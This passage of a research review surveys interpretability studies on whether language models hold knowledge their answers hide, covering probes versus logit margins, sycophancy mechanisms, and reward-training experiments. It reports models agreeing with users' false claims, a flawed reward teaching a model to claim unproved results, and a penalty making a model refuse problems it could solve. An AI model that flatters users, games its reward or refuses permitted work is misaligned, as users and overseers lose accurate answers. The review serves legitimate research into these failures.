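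In Bhatt and Ivanova's experiments, aligned models were generally less biased towards particular answers than their base models. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 59.0% of the time and the aligned version 86.6%. After correcting for this bias, they scored 87.9% and 88.7%, so nearly all of the apparent benefit of post-training on this test came from a better-placed threshold between yes and no. On four-option exam questions, the correction hardly changed accuracy.

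### When no threshold can help

Villuri and colleagues also built a task that the small model could not do, to check that their method would not find hidden knowledge in every case. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left", and the candidate conclusion states where it ends up. Every false position was the true end point of another path, so the position alone does not show whether the conclusion is true, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

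Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The method correctly found almost nothing to recover.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the output logits held less than half of the signal the probe found, a much smaller share than on the logic task. This result fits poorly with the general claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Concealment may be more common when a model has only partly worked out an answer.

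A different failure appeared when the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The information was in the logits, but correcting the answers would require reversing the margin's sign, not just moving the threshold.

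Laubrock found milder reversals with ordinary words, when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On newspaper articles, every probe had an AUC of at least about 0.88, while the aligned Qwen3-8B's answers had one of about 0.24. Laubrock points out that a misplaced threshold cannot push a ranking below chance. Labelled examples also had a different effect here, changing the ranking and not only the cut-off. Sixteen of them raised the AUC of the base version of Gemma 3 4B on short chat messages from about 0.44 to 0.63.

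However, the probes in that study may not reveal much about the models. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the texts themselves contained enough clues for the task. A probe can succeed by reading the text's style from the hidden states, whether or not the model has inferred who wrote it.

### Ten visible features of an answer

Most earlier probing studies let models write their answers freely. To test that setting, Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions, then predicted which were correct. They compared probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness.

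When the researchers labelled answers by matching keywords, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. They then got better labels by having two advanced language models judge the answers. With these labels, the features reached 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the probes reached 0.818 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the features gave no improvement. This is because the models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can see without looking inside the network.

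Keyword labels also depend partly on an answer's surface features, so a probe that detects length or format can appear to detect correctness, even on new problems. The strict judges accepted 5.5% of the answers, compared with 15.7% under the keyword method. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of a problem's difficulty predicted success better than any probe did.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports similar problems on ordinary factual questions. Average answer length predicted errors with an AUC of 0.72 for an aligned Llama model and 0.71 for an aligned Mistral model, close to the best detectors' 0.78 and 0.73. Eigenscore, a detector that uses hidden states, correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89. Judging correctness by shared words also inflated the results. For Mistral on real search queries, the AUC of one probability-based score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when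 a language model judged correctness instead. The study did not test trained probes, but it shows that the controls matter beyond artificial logic problems.

These controls weaken but don't refute the evidence from Orgad and colleagues, who also let models write freely and mostly labelled the answers with automatic rules. Villuri and colleagues did not rerun those datasets, and fragments are a less likely explanation where probes read the exact answer, such as a city's name. Orgad and colleagues also found that their probes outperformed output logits.

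### Why factual recall may be different

The threshold offset cannot explain the 40% average gap that Gekhman and colleagues found in factual recall. Their measure K depends only on the ranking of the answers to each question, and an offset doesn't change that ranking.

Gekhman and colleagues had also already included a form of the logit margin. They computed P(True) from the logits of just two letters, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", so

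P(True) = σ(logit of A − logit of B)

Because σ is an increasing function, P(True) ranks answers in the same order as the margin. The probe still did better than P(True). The use of letters may weaken this comparison, since letters gave unreliable margins in the logic experiments. Asking for words instead might narrow the gap, but it is unlikely to reverse the result because P(True) was the best of the output scores.

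The tasks also differ. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model only has to accept or reject a conclusion. To recall a fact, a model has to retrieve a name from its parameters and rank it above many alternatives. Villuri and colleagues write that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this for yes-or-no logic checks, but they did not test factual recall.

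They acknowledge other limits. Their tasks were artificial and in English, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. They also did not intervene on the hidden states, so they have not shown what inside the network produces the offset.

### What a probe has to beat

Despite these limits, the study sets a sensible minimum standard for any claim of hidden knowledge: researchers should compare the probe with the output logits on the same trials. If they compare it only with the model's written answers, they can mistake a bad threshold for concealment. If the claim concerns accuracy, they should also fit a threshold to the output score, since the probe learned its own threshold from labelled examples. Anyone with access to a model's output probabilities can run this baseline, even without its hidden states.

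*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) shows how much a probe's advantage can depend on the baseline. The researchers studied whether irrelevant details in physics problems, such as the area of the laboratory floor, lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence in the correct answer. A probe predicted this with an AUC of 0.760, well above the 0.651 of a classifier that used the words of the prompt. But a classifier trained on the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, reached 0.727. When the researchers scored the probe and the entropy classifier on the same resampled sets of problems, they found no reliable difference in performance.

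For the helium question, the corresponding baseline is the margin between D and B while the user's opinion is in the prompt. If the opinion adds roughly the same amount to the suggested letter's logit on every question, subtracting that amount would restore most of the correct answers. A probe that reads "helium" from the hidden states would then add little information beyond what is already in the output. If no such correction works but the probe still succeeds, the case for concealed knowledge is much stronger.

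## Is the correct answer formed first and then overridden in late layers?

When a user's opinion changes a model's answer from helium (D) to hydrogen (B), the output logits show only that B scored higher than D. Researchers have proposed three accounts of what happens before the output, each with different predictions for the earlier layers.

If late layers override the correct answer, the margin of D over B should be positive partway through the network and negative at the end. In the biased-retrieval account, the opinion affects the step that selects an option, so D doesn't clearly lead at any layer. In Pandey's account, the network detects the error but agrees anyway. This doesn't require any layer to favour D either, because a signal that hydrogen is wrong doesn't identify helium as the answer.

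### Where the override hypothesis came from

The hypothesis began with *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which used a different kind of misleading prompt. It gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item to classify. Within each prompt, the example labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way. A prompt with wrong labels might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask about beet.

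"Overthinking the Truth" used the logit lens to read the predictions of 11 models at every layer, with prompts whose examples were labeled either correctly or incorrectly. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with both kinds of prompt. After a certain depth, called the critical layer, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. When the examples were incorrect, on all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J at layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model.

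Most of the damage came from attention in the late layers. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy with false examples was 37.4%. Switching off only the late layers' attention raised it to 47.6%, while switching off only the late MLPs raised it to just 38.0%. Attention is made up of many separate heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. Some late heads attended to the labels of similar examples and made those labels more likely, so for "beet" they raised the probability of "sport". Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples on average, while removing five random heads barely helped.

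This is good evidence that late layers can make an answer worse. A fixed preference for one label can't explain the drop, because the accuracy measure compared each label's probability with its own median over the dataset. Belrose and colleagues later saw the same pattern with the tuned lens, which tends to hide late changes.

However, the middle layers had not formed most of the correct answers that the model lost when given false examples. Stopping GPT-J early recovered 10 of the 28 points between its scores with true and false examples. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers gained less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Eight of the 11 models were base models, so the effect doesn't depend on alignment. Forty consistent examples arguably define a new labelling task, which a model might be right to follow. A single sentence of opinion is a different kind of input,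 so the result may not carry over to sycophancy.

### A turning point without a correct answer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for an override in sycophancy. They gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and put a sentence suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each one. The models agreed with the suggestion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Claims of expertise made little difference, but the models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6 points on average.

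The 63.7% figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often an opinion displaces knowledge. Chen and colleagues included only questions that the model answered correctly under every swap of letters and texts. An opinion changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer on 32.8% of these, even though they counted a question if any of the three wrong options succeeded. The two studies used different subjects and prompts, but the comparison suggests many agreements in the first study came from questions where the model had no firm answer.

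To follow the models' preference through the layers, Wang and colleagues defined a decision score for each option x:

DS(x) = (l(x) − min) / (max − min + ε)

Here l(x) is the lens's logit for option x at a layer, min and max are the lowest and highest of the four options' logits there, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The highest option always scores about 1 and the lowest 0. Logits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 therefore give about the same scores as logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the measure shows the order and relative spacing of the options but not how strongly the model prefers one.

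In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers, whether or not the user gave an opinion. The curves separated between layers 16 and 19, with the correct answer pulling ahead when the user gave no opinion and the user's answer pulling ahead when they did. Wang and colleagues place the turning point near layer 19.

They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but that word poorly fits their own reading of the curves. They write that with the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". The knowledge is overridden only in the sense that the model would have used it without the opinion. When the opinion is present, the lens shows no correct answer for later layers to replace, as biased retrieval predicts.

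The patching results don't locate an override either. When the researchers copied a hidden state from the plain run into the run with the opinion, Llama's agreement fell by 36 points, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the network's last layer, where it would largely exchange the two answers no matter which layer the difference between the runs arose in.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

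Chen and colleagues found a way to separate when the user's opinion arrives from when the model chooses an answer. They first applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Up to layer 16, each letter stayed near 25%, with or without an opinion in the prompt. From layer 17 onwards, the correct letter rose sharply when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's letter rose sharply when it did. The correct letter never took the lead in the run with the opinion.

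The opinion could still have had an effect before layer 17 that the lens doesn't detect. Activation patching can show such an effect, but a patch that restores the original letter might act on the opinion or on the ordinary process of choosing a letter. To tell these apart, the researchers created a third version of each question that contains no opinion but swaps the letters of two options, so that helium becomes (B) and hydrogen becomes (D). The model now correctly answers B.

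The opinion and the exchanged letters both change the output from D to B, so comparing them can show which effects are specific to the opinion. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how much this restored the preference for D. With exchanged letters, the patch had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from then on. With the opinion, the patch began to restore the preference around layer 12. Something specific to the opinion had therefore reached the last token about five layers before the model selected an answer.

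The same method identified the attention heads responsible. Some heads in the layers up to 16 had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion, and the researchers call these opinion heads. The important heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both comparisons (a correlation of 0.85), so they seem to retrieve answers in general. Small classifiers trained on each head's output support this division. With an opinion in the prompt, the output of the opinion heads strongly indicated the user's answer but not the correct one, while the output of the later heads indicated whichever answer the model went on to give.

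Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy by as much as 44 points when the prompt included the opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when it didn't. In a gentler test, the researchers took cases where the model had been sycophantic and replaced the outputs of the four strongest heads with those from the run without the opinion. Only 13.5% of the cases stayed sycophantic. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the opinion's effect was spread over more heads, and 18.6% and 23.0% of cases stayed sycophantic after the researchers replaced the outputs of ten heads.

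The opinion heads apparently carry a pointer, something like "the option the user prefers", which the retrieval heads then use to find hydrogen in the prompt. The opinion heads don't simply copy a letter, since eight of the ten strongest were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, and eight of ten were the same for trivia questions without answer options. They also don't seem to carry the answer itself. When the researchers moved a retrieval head's output into a run on an unrelated question, the wrong answer from the original question became much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect.

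*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) similarly finds that the later heads that decide between options mostly copy the option they attend to rather than work out an answer themselves. It identifies rerouted attention as a major mechanism of persuasion by copying only these heads' attention pattern from an unpersuaded run into a persuaded one, leaving the information at each token unchanged.

Together, these experiments make a strong case for biased retrieval when a user names an answer. They also explain why the change looked late in the logit lens, which detects when the model selects an answer but not when the user's opinion arrives earlier. The main gap is that Chen and colleagues examined only the last token. The tokens of option (D) might still encode that helium is correct, even if the retrieval heads do not retrieve that information. In that case, the knowledge would be present in the run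 but would never reach the place where the model forms its answer.

### Why "Are you sure?" works differently

A user can also make a model abandon an answer without suggesting another. In another experiment, the model first answered correctly, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This prompt contains no preferred option for the opinion heads to point to.

Chen and colleagues found that general doubt from the user acts through largely different heads than a proposed answer does. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both cases, and the correlation across all early heads was 0.27. Some heads promoted a change of answer under general doubt but worked against one when the user named an alternative. Several of these heads carried the model's original correct answer in the second round. The researchers infer that they suppress that answer, which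 leads the model to choose another option.

This is closer to an override than anything the same study found for stated opinions, because the model clearly had the correct answer before abandoning it. But the change happens across two turns of a conversation, not between the middle and late layers of one computation. By the second turn, the correct answer is part of the prompt, so a classifier can find it in a head that only copies what the assistant wrote. The evidence that these heads suppress the answer is also indirect, because the researchers do not report how much each head lowers the correct letter's logit.

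The effect was also much less common outside Llama, changing 38.6% of Llama's screened answers but only 10.7% of Mistral's and 0.8% of Gemma's. Gemma's 12 usable cases were too few to analyse its heads.

### Heads that register a false claim

Pandey looked for signs that models register an error, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five developers. In each prompt, the user proposed an answer and asked "Am I correct?", and Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed when the answer was wrong instead of right. A separate measurement compared false and true statements that the model had to judge without a user's opinion.

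The two rankings of heads largely agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, they shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey also told seven models to lie, and the heads most affected by that instruction overlapped with the same set at a rate well above chance.

This overlap is less surprising than the name "sycophancy heads" suggests, because both measurements compare a false claim with a true one and differ mainly in who makes the claim. Chen and colleagues object that heads found this way probably reflect truthfulness and not the influence of the opinion. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Pandey's main point. If the network distinguishes a user's false claims from true ones with the same heads it uses for neutral statements, it detects the user's error.

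It is less clear whether the model detects the error when it goes on to agree with the user. The head scores are averages over all prompts, so a model that usually corrects the user could produce them even if it detected nothing in the cases where it agrees. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the shared heads raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on neutral statements stayed at about 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. The result also means that the intact model acts on the error signal most of the time, since it agrees with only 28% of the false claims. What happened to the signal in that 28% remains unknown.

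Qwen3-8B offers a cleaner test because it agreed with every false claim in the evaluation set. A probe trained to separate its hidden states for users' wrong and right claims also separated false from true neutral statements, with an AUC of 0.85, so the information was present even though the model agreed. But the model's own accuracy on neutral statements was exactly 50%, which is what it would score by giving every statement the same answer. A threshold offset like the one in Villuri and colleagues' logic task could therefore explain both the agreement and the 50% accuracy. Pandey doesn't report how well the model's yes-or-no margin ranked the claims, so this remains possible.

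The heads also affect replies differently across models. Switching them off lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement by 61 points but raised Gemma-2-2B's. The evidence that these heads distinguish true claims from false ones is therefore stronger than the evidence for any general account of how they influence the reply.

### A mid-layer peak that shrinks with size

Pandey also used the logit lens to look for an override across layers. At each layer, the analysis takes the log-odds of the model's two possible replies and subtracts the average for trials in which the model agreed with a wrong user from the average for trials in which it disagreed. The peak excess is the amount by which the largest gap exceeds the final one:

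peak excess = (largest gap − final gap) / final gap

| Model | Layers | Largest gap | Where it occurs | Final gap | Peak excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | layer 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | layer 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | layer 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the peaks in the two smaller models as a sign of detection followed by an override. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap kept growing until the last layer, and Pandey attributes this to a process spread over many layers.

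However, the measure cannot establish an override even in the small models, because it compares two groups of trials and doesn't follow the preference within either group. Suppose the log-odds in favour of correcting the user go from 12 in a middle layer to 5 at the end when the model disagrees, and from −8 to −4 when it agrees. The gap falls from 20 to 9, a peak excess of 122%, but no correct answer has been replaced, because the log-odds favour agreement at both points in every trial where the model ends up agreeing. Separate curves for the two groups would show whether an override occurred.

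The trend with size is also based on three models from three developers, and the models differ in much more than parameter count. Mistral's peak comes two layers before the end, so the term "mid-layer" fits it only loosely. The safest conclusion is that the largest model showed no sign of a late reversal by this measure.

### What further preference training changed

If a model agrees with false claims because of how later components use an error signal, training should be able to change the agreement without removing the signal. Pandey tested this by comparing Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta produced from the same base model with newer post-training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

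Removing the direction that separates wrong from right opinions raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. Pandey takes the larger rise in the newer model to mean that the error signal became more accessible. A simpler reading is that the newer model relies more on the signal when it corrects users. The newer model also started from a much lower rate of agreement, so it had more room to rise.

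In a second pair of models, sycophancy rose instead. Zephyr-7B, trained from Mistral-7B with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, but the rank correlation between the two sets of head scores barely changed (0.846 and 0.848). Preference training can apparently make a model more or less deferential without much effect on which heads distinguish true claims from false ones.

Released models differ in many ways, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment with DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT. In half of the 1,000 pairs of replies used for training, the user was wrong and the preferred reply corrected the error. In the other half, the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. As a control, Pandey trained copies of both models on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled.

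After DPO training, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Pandey trained probes on users' wrong and right claims and tested them on neutral statements, before and after DPO. The probes' AUC changed by 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

This experiment is the best support for the idea that these models register errors without acting on them, since a small amount of training changed their behaviour while the readable signal stayed almost the same. But the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the attention layers, so we would expect most of the hidden states' structure to survive. The experiment also measured the signal over all claims together, not specifically in the trials where the model had given in before training.

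### False facts and shared opinions

When a model agrees with an opinion, such as a view on pineapple on pizza, there is no false claim for it to register. Pandey found that in five models, some of the heads involved in factual agreement were also prominent in agreement with opinions, but they wrote in a direction almost orthogonal to the one for factual errors. Heads that are involved in both kinds of agreement therefore don't necessarily carry the same information in each.

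In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on factual claims with giving in on opinions. In their conversations, the assistant had either corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They trained probes to distinguish replies in which the assistant gave in from those in which it held its position. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual cases had an AUC of 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUCs were 0.91 and 0.61.

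Steering gave the same contrast. In Gemma, the opinion and factual directions were similar (a cosine of 0.84, where 1 means identical), and each changed the rate of agreement in both opinion and factual cases by 63 to 82 points. In Llama, the two directions were nearly perpendicular (a cosine of −0.11). The opinion direction changed agreement on opinions by 59 points, but the factual direction changed it by only 19.

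These probes examined the end of a completed reply, so they can't show whether the correct answer formed first. They do show that two models of similar size can organise sycophancy differently. Much of the detailed evidence for biased retrieval comes from factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, and it may not describe how other models come to endorse an opinion. The data may exaggerate the difference, because unintended differences between the factual and opinion conversations probably remain, as Baez and colleagues acknowledge.

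### Models that reason before answering

All the layerwise results so far concern models that answer immediately. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its early preference for an answer can change as it writes. Feng and colleagues tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using a tuned lens for each model. They used about 3,100 questions with correct answers and a similar number without. They suggested a different answer to the model from the one it had given to the plain question.

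Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had originally answered correctly, it adopted the user's wrong suggestion 38% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a Stanford professor, the figures were 84% and 21%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, reasoning raised the rate from 8% to 17% when the suggestion came from the user.

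The lens readings taken before the model began reasoning resemble those from the studies of direct answers. Without a suggestion, the margin between the two answers stayed near zero in the early and middle layers, then rose in favour of the model's original answer. With a suggestion, the final layers already favoured the suggested answer. An instruction to think step by step weakened this preference before the model generated any text.

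A tuned lens can hide a late override, so not finding the original answer in the lead in the middle layers would, on its own, be weak evidence against one. But Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not find it in the lead with the plain lens either.

To track the margin during the reasoning, Feng and colleagues cut each text into ten equal parts. After each part, they added the words that introduce a final answer and measured the margin again. When the model adopted the suggested answer with or without reasoning, the margin shifted further towards that answer as the text went on. In other cases, the margin first favoured the suggestion and then moved back to the original answer, or did the reverse.

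The researchers conclude that the prompt alone does not determine the outcome. Part of this result is inevitable because they grouped the texts by the answers the model gave with and without reasoning. A text that ends in the suggested answer must have a final margin favoring that answer, and the answer given without reasoning is a fair indication of where the margin starts. The informative finding is that the change in margin builds up during the reasoning.

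The model's written answers sometimes contain something like an override. The most common flaw in sycophantic answers to questions with a correct answer was inconsistency, where the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the conclusion gave the suggested one. A language model did most of this labelling and agreed fairly well with human annotators on a sample. If the reasoning had already reached the correct answer, the model formed that answer and then abandoned it over successive tokens, not successive layers.

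In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on four reasoning models detected the steps that led to sycophantic answers more easily than the steps that led to correct ones. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 3 to 6 points in the other three. The paper hypothesizes that sycophantic steps are easier to detect because the models must actively suppress the correct answer, but the reason could also be that these steps refer to the user's suggestion more often.

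### Which account fits which result

The table matches each main result with the account it supports best.

| Result | Account it fits best |
|---|---|
| Late heads copy false labels from worked examples (Halawi and colleagues) | Late-layer override, though only part of the lost accuracy was available earlier |
| The correct answer never gains a strong lead under a user's opinion (Wang and colleagues) | Biased retrieval |
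| The opinion reaches the last token before the model selects an answer (Chen and colleagues) | Biased retrieval |
| "Are you sure?" engages heads that carry the earlier answer (Chen and colleagues) | Override, but across turns of a conversation |
| The same heads respond to false claims from users and to false statements (Pandey) | Error registered but not acted on |
| Preference training changes agreement but hardly changes the probe's signal (Pandey) | Error registered but not acted on |
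| The mid-layer peak shrinks to zero in the largest model (Pandey) | None clearly, since the measure doesn't follow sycophantic trials separately |
| The final layers lean towards the suggestion before reasoning starts (Feng and colleagues) | Biased retrieval |
| The preference shifts while the model reasons (Feng and colleagues) | Override in some cases, but across tokens |

Biased retrieval and a registered error can occur in the same run. Some heads might carry the information that the user's claim is false while others direct the retrieval step to the option the user named. The two accounts also come from different tasks. Pandey had users ask whether they were correct, so the model had to judge the claim. Chen and colleagues asked for one of four letters, which a model can choose without judging the user's claim. No one has measured the opinion heads and the error signal on the same questions,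 so we still don't know whether the network registers that hydrogen is wrong in the helium example.

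## Does alignment training itself open the gap?

Most of the probing studies of sycophancy and recall examined finished assistants. They found gaps between what a probe can read and what the model answers, but such a gap may be older than the post-training. To find out, researchers have to put the same questions to a model before and after training, and record both its answers and a probe's accuracy each time. If all four results are AUCs, the effect of training is

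change in gap = (probe after − output after) − (probe before − output before)

Suppose that during alignment training the probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.94 and the output's from 0.93 to 0.60. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.34, so training opened it. If the probe had fallen to 0.61, there would still be almost no gap, and training would have damaged the knowledge or the model's access to it. If the output had already scored 0.60 before alignment training, the gap would date from pretraining.

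Attributing the gap to one part of training also requires a control run that changes only that part. Laubrock's comparison of training stages came close to this design. In that comparison, post-training closed a gap that the base models had on negated statements. Other kinds of training have had the opposite effect.

### A reward that pays for unproved claims

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately produced a gap. They used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle lists some facts, some rules (such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2") and a goal. The model answers DERIVABLE and gives a proof, or answers UNDERIVABLE and lists everything that does follow from the facts. A program can check both kinds of answer. Every underivable puzzle is a copy of a derivable one with a single symbol changed in one rule, so the model can't infer the answer from the puzzle's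 length or number of rules.

They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the format to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an aligned model with 3 billion parameters, which then recognised 99% of the underivable puzzles. They then trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each puzzle, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They deliberately made the reward flawed by giving b = 0.6 for the answer DERIVABLE even without a valid proof. The answer UNDERIVABLE received a reward of r, but only with a valid list, and the model's lists were valid 77% of the time (p = 0.77).

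When r was 0.62, an honest attempt earned 0.77 × 0.62, or 0.48 on average, while the unproved claim always earned 0.6. In a group with four answers of each kind, the average is 0.54, so training reinforces the false claim. After 40 steps, the model recognised only 1 or 2% of underivable puzzles, and by step 60 none. When r was 0.83, an honest attempt earned 0.64, and two runs ended at 94% and 96%. To a first approximation, the correct answer survives if

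p · r / b > 1

The researchers fitted a probe on the model before reinforcement learning, using the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The probe was 99% accurate on that model, and they applied it unchanged to the trained models. In ten runs, the model had collapsed into answering DERIVABLE to almost everything, but the frozen probe still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Refitted probes were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, its AUC in six collapsed runs was 0.90 to 0.95.

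This is strong evidence that training opened the gap, because the model gave the right answers beforehand and the same probe worked before and after training. A control experiment supports the role of the reward. With r at 0.74, an honest attempt earned slightly less reward on average than the unproved claim, and four runs first lost most of their correct answers. They recovered to between 68% and 85% after practice raised the share of valid lists to about 87%, which brought the average reward for honest attempts above 0.6. In four control runs, the answer UNDERIVABLE received r at random, with the same average reward at the start but no bonus for a valid list. All four ended at 1% or below.

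### Another misplaced threshold?

In the collapsed models, the frozen probe still generally scored derivable puzzles above underivable ones, but at its original cut-off it classified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable. The average score of underivable puzzles had risen from below zero to between +2 and +13, while derivable puzzles averaged +22 to +27. A higher cut-off would separate most of them again.

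The same may be true of the output. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how an update computed on one puzzle changes the model's leaning towards DERIVABLE or UNDERIVABLE on another. An update from derivable puzzles moved the underivable ones about as far as an update from other underivable puzzles did (a ratio of 1.03). Training therefore acted much like a single bias added to every puzzle. This also explains why some runs got worse before they got better. DERIVABLE is the right answer to half the puzzles, and what the model learns from those spills over onto the rest. The researchers add a term κ for this spillover, so that the correct answer gains ground at a given step only if

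p · r / b > 1 + κ

The term shrinks once the model has settled on the right answer to the derivable puzzles.

If training mostly added a bias, the collapsed models' logit margins might still rank the puzzles well, like those of the small model in Villuri and colleagues' experiments that answered YES to every logic problem. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the probe with the models' answers, not with their margins. Their result therefore establishes a gap between the probe and the answers, but that gap may come from a misplaced threshold rather than concealed knowledge.

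### Training a model to decline

The same arithmetic can produce evasive answers. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is positive only when

λ < p / (1 − p)

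The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the penalty limit at 2.34. With a penalty a quarter of that size, it declined 1% and 3% of held-out problems in two runs. With a penalty four times the limit, it declined at least 99% in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

The researchers did not probe these models, but the earlier solutions show that the ability existed just before training. It also improved as the refusals spread. Accuracy on the training problems that the models still answered rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other.

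A reward can also cause the reverse error. Two small models learned to label Python programs as correct or buggy, and they earned a reward for reporting a bug only if they gave an input that exposed it. When honest bug reports earned three times as much reward on average as the answer "correct", the models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

All these runs started from models that were already aligned, and the largest had 3.8 billion parameters. They show what reinforcement learning can do under a badly designed reward, but ordinary assistants may not have gone through anything similar. Still, it is easy to accidentally create a reward for giving answers nobody can check.

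### Fine-tuning that removes "I don't know"

Many assistants learn during post-training to admit when they can't answer a question, and companies often then fine-tune them for a particular task. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. Afterward, the model more often invented answers when it should have expressed uncertainty.

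Shi and colleagues then trained linear probes to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones in FalseQA, a test built around questions with false premises. The probes had high AUCs at every layer of the fine-tuned model, whether they were fitted on that model or fitted before the fine-tuning and applied unchanged. Another 60 training steps on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the original behaviour. They conclude that the model still recognises the limits of its knowledge and has lost only the ability to express them.

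The probe results fit this conclusion, but the recovery is less convincing. The main measure, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of 67. On FalseQA, one full round of retraining on "I don't know" examples raised F1 from 56.5 to 68.6, but the difference between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions fell from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. The retraining mainly made the model more likely to refuse questions of both kinds. If the two kinds are equally common, these figures imply that refusals rose from about 50% to 86% on unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% on answerable ones.

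The researchers' own repair method did better on other tests. It restores the earlier values of the neurons that matter most for admitting ignorance and adjusts them to fit the rest of the network, which changes about 20% of the parameters. On questions about invented concepts, the difference in refusal rates rose from 13.8 to 35.8 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% before, 30.3% after). Restoring old parameters therefore recovered some real discrimination, but on FalseQA the difference fell to 17.6 points.

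The probes may also have detected something other than the model's knowledge. A false premise often combines things that don't belong together, and a probe could detect that mismatch in the hidden states whether or not the model can tell what it knows. Even if the probes did track the model's knowledge, the study doesn't show that alignment opened the gap. The starting model was a finished assistant, so alignment had presumably taught the behaviour that the later training suppressed.

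### The same information in a new direction

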